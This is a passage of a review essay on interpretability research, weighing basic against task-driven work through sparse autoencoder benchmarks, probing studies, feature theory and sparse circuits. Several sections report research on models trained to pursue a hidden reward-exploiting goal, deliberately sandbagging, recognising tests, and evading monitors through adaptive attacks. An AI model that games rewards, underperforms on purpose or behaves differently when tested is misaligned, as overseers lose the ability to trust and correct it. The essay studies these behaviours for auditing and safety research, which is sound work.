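Of Potts's examples, induction heads best support the case for basic research. A state space model reads a text in order and carries forward a summary of fixed size, whereas an attention head can look back at any earlier word. Induction heads look back in this way to continue a repeated phrase, so designers of state space models could check whether their models had the same ability. Potts names two designs that benefited, H3 and BASED. The people who discovered induction heads were reverse engineering language models, not trying to design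 a competitor.

Potts also mentions register tokens, extra inputs that carry no part of the image and give a vision model somewhere to store intermediate results. He also cites positional encodings, which give a language model each word's position in the text. Early versions gave every position its own fixed code and worked poorly on long texts. According to Potts, careful study of these limits led to the encodings that helped make today's very long inputs possible. Analysis succeeded here, but the researchers began with a known limitation of a model, much as a task-driven project would.

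Potts does not ask whether designers would have made these improvements anyway. He also counts informal, ad hoc analysis as interpretability. Nearly every improvement qualifies under that definition, because hardly anyone improves a model without first looking at how it behaves. His argument may be a fair reply to someone who thinks analysis is worthless, but it doesn't help a funder choose between a study of superposition and a better monitor.

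He is more cautious about safety, where he said in August 2025 that he still had no success story. When GPT-4o became excessively flattering, people noticed from its answers, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, no study of the model's internals played a part. Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5, which came out later that year, would probably have been a better example than any he had.

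### Why counting back from successes flatters basic research

All of these histories start from something that worked. Suppose researchers complete 200 basic projects, toolmakers use the findings of four, and nine out of ten successful tools rely on at least one of those four. Counting back from the tools would show that 90 per cent of them rest on basic research, even though only 2 per cent of the projects led to a tool. A funder choosing the next project needs the 2 per cent figure. The months that Google DeepMind spent lowering the reconstruction error of SAEs would be among the 200 projects, but no tool traces back to that work.

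Popular findings also get counted several times. Steering vectors and probes both rely on the idea that concepts correspond to directions, so two successful tools may be evidence of only one useful discovery. The result also depends on where the search stops, because every neural network relies on calculus and a long enough search will always reach basic science.

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) measured interpretability's influence on natural language processing research in two ways. They first looked at 456 papers from outside interpretability that had been strongly influenced by one of the field's ten most-cited papers, and found that over a third proposed new methods. Because they had chosen the papers for that influence, this share doesn't measure how often interpretability research leads to new methods. They then took the 50 most-cited papers from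 outside the field, regardless of what had influenced them, and found that interpretability had strongly influenced 22. They concluded that the most influential work cites interpretability but is probably not driven by it.

Even 22 out of 50 may be too high, because software judged the strength of the influence from the citations, and the category "interpretability and analysis" included studies of how models behave as well as what happens inside them. The count may also be too low, because the study covered papers linked to two conferences and could easily have missed the blog posts where much of the field publishes.

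Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in the field. Most thought that without interpretability, progress over the previous five years would have been slower but not impossible. Respondents who worked on interpretability gave it less credit than the others did. If the majority is right, a basic finding usually makes a tool arrive sooner. That could still matter a great deal for safety if the tool would otherwise arrive after the system it was meant to check.

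Tracing existing tools back to their origins can also undervalue basic research, because it leaves out tools that don't exist yet. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the monitor. A monitor that could stop them might depend on a basic finding that nobody has made. Recent findings may also be undervalued because they have not had time to lead to tools. It took ten years to get from arithmetic on word vectors to a steering vector made from two prompts. At that pace, *Toy Models of Superposition*, published in 2022, would not produce practical results until 2032.

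## Reading a test against baselines: what it shows and what it leaves out

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a more mixed record than steering vectors and probes, which are interpretability's success stories. In three large comparisons from early 2025, simpler methods usually did better than SAEs, and Google DeepMind cut back its work on SAEs partly because of these results. Critics of task-driven research fear that such comparisons end useful work for the wrong reasons. Whether they do depends on which tasks the method did worse on, and why.

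### Steering and detecting concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen ways of detecting and steering concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google. The concepts came from a public list of labels for SAE features, 500 for each of the four layers studied. Each concept had 144 labelled training examples, made up of texts that a language model wrote to contain the concept and texts that lacked it. The test set also included harder cases, in which a word related to the concept appeared in a different sense.

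The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above a text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For steering, Gemma answered everyday instructions while each method pushed it towards the concept. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, 3/(1/a + 1/b + 1/c). Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any rating gives zero overall.

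| Method | Detection (0.5 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of further training | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

The difference between average activations is a steering vector made from many examples instead of one pair of prompts. It beat the labelled SAE features by a wide margin at detection. At steering, it won 59 per cent of the direct comparisons with them, but neither method came close to prompting. Steering vectors can still be the best tool for an unusual job, even if they lose badly on ordinary requests. Google DeepMind, for example, can't think of a method it would expect to do better at suppressing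 Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests.

Most of the SAEs' deficit in detection came from their labels. When Wu and colleagues chose features using the training examples instead of a language model's labels, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that the poor results are at least partly due to the labelling, which tends to pick out particular words and miss more abstract ideas. That may also be why counting words did so well without looking inside the network. Choosing features this way did not improve steering, however.

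The linear probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts and among the worst at steering. So a direction that can be used to detect a concept may work poorly for making the model express it. This matters to basic research because Barez and colleagues define a feature as something that works for both. Wu and colleagues set out to compare tools, but their results are also evidence about what a feature is.

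Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, in May 2026. They relabelled SAE features by matching them to user tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches from each site they used. On several of the sites, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still not as well as prompting.

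The two results are hard to compare directly because Jørgensen and Hansen report their best matches, while Wu and colleagues averaged over hundreds of features. Jørgensen and Hansen also used different concepts, which were apparently easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. They say that AxBench used the same steering strength for every feature, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept. In a more informative check, the features Jørgensen and Hansen had selected steered better than random ones even under the old labels. Some SAE features therefore steer a model much better than the AxBench average suggests. But finding them took labelled data, and SAEs had appealed to researchers partly because they were supposed to work without it.

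Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that prompting is an unfair baseline, because developers train language models to follow instructions. That doesn't matter to someone who just wants a poem about baseball and can ask for one. But the objection is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether an SAE has found a direction the model uses, since the success of a prompt has no bearing on that.

### Looking for conditions that favour SAEs

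In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for situations in which SAEs should help. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had made the front page or whether a place in New York was in Manhattan. Their SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes, whereas an ordinary linear probe can use every number in an activation. If those features stand for real concepts, a probe limited to a few of them should be less easily misled by coincidences in the training data.

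The researchers made the tasks harder by cutting the number of examples, making one class much rarer than the other, mislabelling some examples, or testing the probes on a different kind of text from the training data. To avoid picking out only the SAEs' best results, they simulated someone who tries five standard methods, keeps whichever does best on a validation set, and uses it on new data. They checked whether adding SAE probes to the choices improved the result on the new data.

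Adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on the unmodified tasks, where the procedure chose an SAE probe 14 times out of 113. This can happen when a method does well on the validation set by luck. Adding SAE probes also brought no average improvement when examples were scarce or one class was rare. With wrong labels or a different kind of text, the validation set was no longer a good guide, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with an ordinary linear probe and found that the SAE probe did worse.

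An earlier Anthropic study found that SAE probes had a slight advantage when they could use information from every token in a text, not only the last. Kantamneni and colleagues at first saw something similar. Their SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of datasets when limited to the last token, and on 19.6 per cent when they could use every token. That figure fell to 8.7 per cent after they built a baseline that could also combine information across tokens. In a post titled *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers write that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they had worked hard enough on the baselines.

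### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task closer to a real safety application, detecting when a user is asking for something harmful. They included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to break its rules, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words are in a dangerous-sounding text. For the final test they used new datasets, new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmless requests look harmful. This measures out-of-distribution generalisation, which is how well a method works on examples unlike those it learned from.

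An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, scoring 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data (on the same scale as the detection scores in AxBench). A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, SAE probes did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar data. Training the SAE further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

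The researchers then gave linear probes the SAE's reconstructions of the activations instead of the originals. The score fell by only 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data, so the information the SAE had lost mattered mainly on unfamiliar data.

The comparison understates how useful the SAE was, because the SAE also helped the linear probe that beat it. In an early version of the data, one of the best SAE features for picking out harmless requests turned out to respond to question marks. All the harmful examples were instructions, so a probe could have scored well just by recognising questions. After the researchers corrected this and similar flaws, the linear probe could no longer rely on them.

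The three results against SAEs are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both probing studies. Smith and colleagues mention an exception, a study in which SAEs beat the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a kind of code for matching text, but they consider such settings rather contrived. In another study that Google DeepMind cites, SAEs seemed better for detecting personal information, although the baselines did better when all the text was in English. Smith and colleagues would not have changed direction because of their own result alone, but they were concerned that clear successes were so rare after so much work on SAEs.

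### What researchers learned from losing

Google DeepMind had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly wrong. The team thinks such results teach more than reconstruction scores, and Kantamneni and colleagues provide some support for that view. They compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Researchers who looked only at reconstruction would have seen steady progress, because the newer designs rebuilt activations better for a given number of active features, but any improvement in probing was too small to distinguish from chance.

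Scientific predictions must be able to fail, and here a failure led to a discovery about SAE features. One task was to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". An SAE feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 in English but only 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French. They first suspected that the probe was also relying on irrelevant features, but removing those helped only a little. They then translated the phrase into 15 languages and checked how the feature responded to each version. It responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one, so it largely represented an English expression rather than the concept of a living room.

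A proponent of task-driven work can fairly count this as basic science, because nobody would have noticed the problem without a demanding test. But the score alone did not reveal it. The researchers had to keep investigating after the SAE did worse than the baselines, and a team that only wanted the best classifier would have had no reason to.

Smith and colleagues did not get that far with harmful intent. They offer four possible explanations for their result:

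- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help much.
- The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts, but not cleanly.
- Some of the relevant directions may be missing from the SAE's dictionary.
- The dictionary may represent misleading cues just as well as useful ones, so a probe restricted to a few features has no reason to prefer the useful ones.

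The first explanation would be a serious problem for SAEs as a method. The second and third would be reasons to train better SAEs, and the fourth would be a reason to remove features that represent misleading cues. The researchers suspect a mixture. The experiment with rebuilt activations shows that the SAE loses relevant information, which fits the second and third explanations but does not rule out the others. The researchers also became less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. So the result refuted a prediction that rested on several assumptions, but did not show which of them was wrong.

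### Finding things nobody was looking for

All of these tests began with a concept that the researchers had already chosen. Probes do well in that setting, but they need labelled examples, which researchers can't collect for a concept they haven't thought of.

An SAE can reveal a concept no one was looking for. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were studying hallucinations when they came across SAE features for known and unknown people and things. A probe could easily have detected the distinction once someone had suggested it. They confirmed the finding by steering the model between answering and claiming not to know. Google DeepMind points out that this would normally be an easy test to cheat on, since many steering vectors could disrupt a model's tendency to say "I don't know". The result was more convincing here because they had found the features without reference to refusing to answer.

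Discovery has baselines too, but the comparison is harder to make. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to find a flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text, where the AI text was more likely to end in a full stop. They then showed that an ordinary probe could reveal the same flaw by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text, where it responded most strongly to punctuation. They also used an SAE to discover that many sentences in a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences had the wrong label, and an ordinary probe could find those errors as well.

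These results show that researchers could have made the discoveries with a simpler tool, but not that they would have. Smith and colleagues are undecided about whether they needed an SAE to find their question-mark problem. They say at one point that they could plausibly have found such flaws without an SAE given more time, and at another that they might never have noticed this one with probes alone. The comparisons of early 2025 were never meant to measure how much an SAE helps researchers make discoveries. A better test of that would give two groups of researchers the same unfamiliar model or dataset, provide only one group with an SAE, and count the true and surprising things each group finds in a week.

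### The auditing game

The hidden-goal exercise, or auditing game, that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025 comes closer. They gave their model the goal of doing whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. Reward models score a language model's answers during training, and they make systematic mistakes. The researchers first taught the model about several of these mistakes, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a set of habits.

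Four teams then investigated the model. Three worked out the objective using SAEs, searches of the training data, and attempts to trick the model into revealing it. The fourth team failed to find the objective. It could only talk to the model, without access to its internals or training data.

In this task, success means understanding something about the model. The organisers know the right answer, and any method is allowed. Such a task is a good reply to critics who think proxy tasks must be narrow benchmarks. The format also works for other questions. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, from December 2025, uses it to study models that deliberately underperform.

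Searching the training data by meaning was a strong baseline, but that data contained incriminating texts. Google DeepMind finds it "highly unclear" that such a search would work on a real hidden goal, since nobody would have written documents about it.

The fourth team's failure is also hard to interpret. It lacked both the internals and the data, so either could have made the difference, and with only four teams, skill or luck could have too. A more informative game would give some teams only the internals and others only the data. Even a clear win for SAEs would mainly show that they can help people find one model's goal, and researchers could win many such games without learning what a feature is.

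### Two scoreboards

The blogger yogesh, who worries that metrics will crowd out understanding, thinks researchers judged by both standards do badly on each. Working with a model's internals takes a lot of effort, so they improve the metric more slowly than people who will use any method that works, and they also can't pursue understanding for its own sake. yogesh doesn't call the approach useless, but wants researchers to commit to either understanding the model or improving the metric.

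The complaint about cost does not fit the SAE results very well. In both probing studies, the methods that beat SAEs also used the model's activations, so the studies compared two ways of using internals. Prompting did beat SAEs at steering, but that comparison favored SAEs because the scores left out the cost of training them. Wu and colleagues note that the supervised methods that beat SAEs at detection were much cheaper to train. That difference matters to anyone choosing a tool, unless somebody else has already trained the SAEs and released them, as with Gemma.

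yogesh's other worry, that the metric ends research before anyone has understood the result, has more support. Smith and colleagues had four explanations for the failure of their SAE probes when the team moved on. They recommended that future work on SAEs study exactly such limitations, but they left most of that work to others. Still, they did not abandon understanding. They planned to study what changes between two versions of a model, how deliberately deceptive models work, and how to interpret models that reason step by step. The comparison moved effort from one set of questions about models to another. That would be a loss to basic science only if the questions they left were more fundamental or more likely to lead somewhere.

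In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) believe the field has the opposite problem. In their view, researchers can publish a new method without showing that it is useful, while reviewers may dismiss practical work as "merely engineering". They propose judging interpretability research by whether it changes decisions outside the field. A finding does well by this standard if it leads to a precise recommendation and someone has shown that following it works. In their checklist, they ask researchers to beat standard baselines such as prompting and further training, and to use large models and realistic data.

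They do not ask this of all research, and they call exploration that suggests no particular action "imperative to drive the field forward". One of their examples is a 2021 paper that described certain layers of a language model as a memory, in which patterns in the text retrieve stored information. The paper had no immediate application, but it helped others develop methods for editing facts inside a model.

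If Orgad and colleagues are right about publishing, baselines are less of a threat to basic research than yogesh thinks. But their evidence is thin. They report that 21.8 per cent of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable. We can't infer much from this about ordinary conferences, or about which projects supervisors cancel. yogesh has no count of cancelled projects either. The checklist at the front of the paper also leaves out the exemption, so a reviewer who relied on the checklist could reject a study of small artificial networks for not using large models, even though Orgad and colleagues would want it to go ahead.

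### When a measure becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good guide once people try hard enough to improve it. Google DeepMind accepts that this applies to proxy tasks. It advises researchers to keep asking how the task could diverge from the real goal, to test their methods on different data, and to change the task if it no longer tracks the goal. This is sensible, but it works only if someone notices the divergence, and nobody can check a proxy for future AI systems against those systems until they exist.

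Basic researchers face the same danger, because interpretability's own measures can mislead too. One common way to evaluate an SAE is to measure how easy its features are to explain on average. Smith and colleagues describe how an SAE could score well on this measure while explaining almost nothing. Such an SAE might have 100,000 features for a layer with 4,000 dimensions. Of these, 96,000 each respond to a single pair of tokens and are easy to explain. The other 4,000 can't be interpreted, but they reconstruct the entire activation. The SAE would score well because 96 per cent of its features are easy to explain, even though it depends on the rest. Smith and colleagues prefer to give more weight to features that are active more often, which would reveal the problem.

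Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic protects its measures by using them late. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, it made sense to adjust a steering vector until the model stopped recognising tests, but not until it misbehaved, because almost any model will misbehave if steered hard enough in the right direction. The rate of misbehaviour was informative only because nobody had tried to raise it. Even so, the protection was incomplete, since the well-known figure of 8 per cent was the highest of 14 results.

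A group that uses tasks only at the end can spend months on an idea before finding out that it is wrong. Google DeepMind's work on reconstruction error shows how this can happen. Using a task throughout the project gives earlier warnings, but researchers who adjust their methods after every result gradually fit those methods to the task. One compromise is to use one task during the project and keep a different one for the end. Kantamneni and colleagues did a version of this, choosing methods on one set of data and scoring them on another, though both sets usually came from the same source. Smith and colleagues ran a stricter test by using new jailbreaks.

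### Does a loss count against the tool, the theory or neither?

A method can lose to a baseline because it is a poor tool, because the theory behind it is wrong, or because of the design of the comparison. Four checks help tell these causes apart.

1. **Was the comparison fair?** Both methods should have had the same labelled data and similar effort spent on tuning. If not, repeat the test before drawing conclusions. The SAEs' score of 0.695 for detection in AxBench is an example, because better-chosen features raised it to 0.917.
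2. **Could someone doing this job use the baseline?** If so, the loss counts against the tool for this job and others like it. Losing at detecting a known concept doesn't count against a tool for finding unknown ones.
3. **Did the theory predict a win?** Write down how likely a win would be if the theory were true, and how likely if it were false. Suppose the answers are 60 and 30 per cent. The chances of losing are then 40 and 70 per cent, so a loss lowers a 50 per cent belief in the theory to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.7), or about 36 per cent. If a win was only 35 per cent likely even with the theory true, the same loss lowers the belief to just 48 per cent.
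4. **Where did the method fail?** Look for the step at which it went wrong, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with the French sentences. Until someone finds that step, the loss counts against the whole set of assumptions behind the prediction and not against any one of them.

By these standards, the harmful-intent result is clear evidence against current SAEs as classifiers. It is only weak evidence against the idea that models build complex concepts out of simpler ones, because Smith and colleagues now doubt that this idea implied SAEs would beat the baselines. The result also supports the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, since a linear probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even when it was disguised in unfamiliar ways.

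A stronger test of the theory would use a network whose real features researchers already know. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest models trained on board games, where the position of every piece is known. If SAEs found those features and their probes still did worse than the baselines, that would suggest that even the right features give a classifier little advantage. If SAEs missed them, the problem would be the SAEs or the assumptions about features behind their design.

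## The basic questions: what features are and how computation is organised

The assumptions about features behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fit into one short equation, which is also a formal version of the linear representation hypothesis:

f(x) = Az(x)

Here x is the input, such as a text, and f(x) is the activation, the list of d numbers that a layer computes from it. A is a table with d rows and M columns, and each column is the arrow for one of the model's M features. z(x) is a list of M numbers, the strength of each feature in x. Multiplying A by z(x) scales each arrow by its feature's strength and adds up the results.

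The small network with arrows for French, code and verse has d = 2 and M = 3. For code with French comments, z is (1, 1, 0), so the activation is (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87).

The hypothesis also requires z(x) to be sparse. For any one text, at most K entries of z(x) can be nonzero, and K is far smaller than M. Without this condition the equation would rule out almost nothing, because with more arrows than dimensions there are infinitely many ways to write the same activation as a sum of arrows.

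An SAE's dictionary is an estimate of A, and the entries it activates are an estimate of z(x). Nobody knows M or K for a real language model, or whether a model has only one correct A. The equation also describes only what a layer contains, not how the next layer uses it.

### What counts as a feature

Researchers use the word "feature" for at least four different things.

| Meaning | Example for French | Evidence that would show it |
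|---|---|---|
| Direction | An arrow in activation space that goes with French text | A probe along the arrow separates French texts from others |
| Dictionary element | An SAE entry that becomes active on French text | The entry responds to French and helps to rebuild the activations |
| Circuit component | A neuron that detects French and passes the result on | Switching it off stops the model from continuing in French |
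| Causal variable | The language of the text, as something that could change while all else stays the same | Changing it inside the model has the same effect as translating the text |

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that results become hard to compare when researchers use one word for several quantities. They sort claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". The lowest rung covers claims that certain activations predict that a model will refuse a request. The next covers claims that changing those activations changes how often it refuses. The top rung covers claims about a single case, such as that a different activation would have made the model refuse a particular request it granted.

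Evidence from a lower rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. An SAE and its labels provide evidence only on the lowest rung, yet researchers often describe SAE features as if they were the model's own set of concepts. Joshi and colleagues point out that automatic labels can score well even on random structure, and that an easily interpreted dictionary may not be the only one that fits.

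Two other papers distinguish a concept from the thing that represents it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as a function of the text, which exists whether or not any model represents it. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) reserves "feature" for a concept the model actually uses and calls an SAE entry a "latent". The distinction is useful because if every SAE entry counted as a feature by definition, nobody could ask whether the SAE had found the right ones.

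### Evidence that strains the equation

If a model has one correct A, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same arrows, but often they don't. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, cite work by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, among others, in which SAEs learned different features when only the random starting point of training differed. A broad feature in a small SAE can also "split" into several narrow ones in a larger SAE, where the broad one disappears. In their survey, Barez and colleagues list both problems among the known failure modes of SAEs.

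The design of the SAE also influences what it finds. Two features with overlapping arrows interfere only when both are present, so *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) multiplies three quantities: how much the arrows overlap, how often the features occur together, and how strong they are when they do. The arrows for French and code overlap by −0.5. If the two features occur together in 1 text in 100, each at strength 1, the product is −0.005. Two arrows that overlap by only −0.05 give the same product if their features occur together in 1 text in 10 at the same strength.

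Costa and Tolooshams then trained several kinds of SAE on the same small language model. Tightly constrained designs pushed apart the directions of features that occur together, while looser designs kept some of the overlap. So the angle between two directions in a dictionary may depend on the SAE's design as well as on the model.

Some concepts do not fit a single arrow. Costa and Tolooshams cite findings that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Seven arrows, one for each day, could still satisfy the equation, but a list of seven separate features leaves out the order of the days, which appears only in the angles between the arrows. The whole circle could be one feature under the definition that Barez and colleagues use. Peng and colleagues think the two descriptions are compatible, because separate features that tend to be active together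 can trace out a curve. Small groups of features in their own SAEs reproduced such shapes for dates and colours.

The equation also implies that meanings add up. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should activate new SAE entries without switching off those for "shovel". Bolik and colleagues tested this with 200 nouns, adding up to five adjectives to each. In artificial data with known features, large enough SAEs behaved as expected. In real language models, entries that had been active for the plain noun switched off, and the changes did not match people's sense of how much the meaning had changed. Most of the reported results come from a model with only 270 million parameters. They also don't establish whether the SAE causes the mismatch or the model represents a yellow shovel as something other than a shovel plus yellow.

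### How many features a layer can hold

Garg and colleagues work out what follows if the equation is exactly true. They separate two ideas that researchers had often treated as one. Linear representation means the activation is a sum of arrows. Linear accessibility means one can also read each feature back by multiplying the activation by a fixed list of numbers and adding the products.

In the toy network, code with French comments produces the activation (0.5, 0.87). This simple kind of reading gives 0.5 for French and 0.5 for code, although both are fully present. Someone who knows the three arrows, that at most two features are present, and that no feature has a negative value can still work out the right answer, because only French at 1 and code at 1 produce that activation. The activation contains all the information, but extracting it takes more than multiplying and adding. This matters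 because each layer of a network starts by multiplying and adding.

If any method of reading is allowed, older results show that the number of dimensions need only grow in proportion to K log(M/K). Garg and colleagues prove that linear reading takes more, roughly K² log M. The first half of the proof shows that this many dimensions are enough:

1. Choose arrows of length 1 so that any two overlap by less than ε/K, where ε is the largest error a reading may have.
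2. At most K features are present, so the total interference with any reading is less than K × ε/K = ε.
3. Random arrows almost always meet the first condition once the number of dimensions reaches about 4K² ln M/ε².

Suppose a layer stores a million features, at most five are present at once, and each reading must be within 0.5 of the truth. Step 3 then gives about 5,500 dimensions. A billion features would need only about 8,300, but a million features with up to ten present at once would need about 22,000. So a layer can store far more features than it has dimensions, provided that few of them are present at a time.

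The second half of the proof shows that no other arrangement does much better. It uses a table of how strongly each feature's reading responds to every feature's arrow. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, since each reading has to register its own feature. By a known theorem, if there are too few dimensions, any large enough group of features must include a pair that interferes noticeably. Such pairs are then so common that some reading gets interference from at least 2K other features. At least K of these shift the reading in the same direction, and a text with exactly K of those features produces an error above the limit.

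The proof shows that superposition on a huge scale is possible without making features hard for the next layer to use. Elhage and colleagues had shown this only for tiny networks. The proof covers the worst case and does not establish how many features a real model learns.

Garg and colleagues also found that the vector for writing a feature into an activation can differ from the vector for reading it out. The two can be almost at right angles, because the reading only has to be unaffected by the writing vectors of other features. This may explain why linear probes detected concepts so well in AxBench but steered so badly, since a probe learns the reading vector and steering requires the writing vector. The difference between average activations on texts with and without the concept should be closer to the writing vector, as long as other features are equally common in both sets of texts,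 and it did steer better than the probe. This explanation is untested, and it would not apply to a model that keeps all these vectors close to length 1, because the reading and writing vectors would then have to nearly coincide.

### When there is only one correct dictionary

The same three researchers next asked whether a model could have several equally good dictionaries. The theorem in Peng and colleagues' work rests on three assumptions:

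- The equation holds exactly for every input, with at most K features present and none of them negative.
- The arrows are distinct enough that two different sparse lists never produce the same activation.
- Every combination of K features occurs somewhere, and their strengths vary freely.

If all three are true, any dictionary that reproduces the activations needs at least K entries for some inputs. If it has fewer than M entries in total, some inputs need at least 2K. A dictionary with M entries that never needs more than K per input must be the same as the original, except perhaps for the order of its entries. Peng and colleagues call these entries "atomic" features.

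They give an example from everyday language. Someone who always sees a tree next to a pavement might save space by using a single word for both. But to describe a tree on its own, that person would need the combined word plus another meaning "without the pavement". Separate words are more efficient once the two things can appear apart.

The proof compares the true dictionary with a rival. Each true arrow must be a sum of a few of the rival's arrows, so one can draw a line from it to each arrow in that sum. If every input needs fewer than 2K of the rival's arrows, there are enough lines to pair every true arrow with a different rival arrow, so the rival has at least M arrows. The researchers proved narrower versions of their theorems themselves, then used AI to prove the most general versions, and checked the results with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

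This is the kind of result Joshi and colleagues ask for, since it states the conditions under which the data determine a single answer. But those conditions are hard to meet, because in real text many combinations never occur and some features always occur together, as "San Francisco" does with "California". Peng and colleagues also admit that the conclusion is so strong that one could see it as a reason to doubt the hypothesis.

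Their second theorem makes the idea testable. Nobody can train an SAE with exactly the right number of entries, so they asked what a smaller one would learn. They prove that it recovers the most common atomic features, those common enough relative to the combined frequency of all the features it has no room for. Larger SAEs should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones, and part of a small SAE's reconstruction error should consist of concepts that a larger one would find. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, an SAE with 10,000 entries is certain to recover only roughly the 100 most common features, up to a constant factor, although SAEs recovered many more in simulations.

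The theory also explains splitting. Suppose a model has features for pets, dogs and cats, and the pet feature is present whenever the dog or cat feature is. An SAE with one entry for them learns roughly "pet". With two entries, the best pair is "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so the general pet feature disappears. With three, the SAE can learn pet, dog and cat separately.

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, mostly for use in search. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70 per cent of the arrows in the SAEs with 4,096 entries had a close match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their arrows. With principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, the overlap was at most 15 per cent and usually about 1 per cent.

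They also saw a lost feature return in a larger SAE. With 2,048 entries, the SAE had no single feature for all words beginning with "a". Its most general one activated on every word in the "ah" group but only 24 to 39 per cent of the words in three other groups. With 131,072 entries, a single feature activated on between 93 and 100 per cent of the words in each group. The dip in coverage disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use more entries at once, so splitting may come mainly from making SAEs too sparse.

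These results make the instability of SAEs seem less damaging, since two SAEs can differ in many rare features and still agree on the common ones. But about 30 per cent of the feature directions had no lasting match, and nobody has yet repeated the tests on the inner layers of a chatbot. Stable features may also reflect stable topics in the texts, so it would take stronger evidence to show that a model uses these features to compute.

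### From two dozen attention heads to a dozen nodes

A circuit shows how a model uses what it represents, which even a perfect dictionary would not show. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit for indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When Ann and Ben went to the shop, Ben gave a drink to" with "Ann". Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, discusses it in his essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The circuit contains more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels (the separate numbers a head can carry from one position to another), for a total of more than 1,500 channels. The circuit also leaves out the layers that process each position on its own.

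Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, changed the model instead of the tool used to interpret it. They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily share a concept with many other neurons.

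The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (individual neurons or channels) that could still do it when every other node was frozen at its average value. These sets, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed only the nodes in a circuit, performance collapsed.

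The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. An early layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes.

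Another circuit decides whether a list in code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the average is above a threshold. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. The model did fail on them, as did dense models of similar ability. Google DeepMind would count this confirmed prediction as a proxy task, even though the purpose of the work was to understand the models.

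Gao estimates that his team can now use half a dozen channels and neurons to explain behaviours about as complex as indirect object identification. The comparison with Wang and colleagues is uneven, because they explained an existing model, while Gao and colleagues built models to be easier to explain. Gao and colleagues also chose the three circuits they studied by hand for their apparent simplicity, and only partly explained one of these, which tracks the type of a variable. Gao concedes the point about new models but guesses that the method will extend to existing ones.

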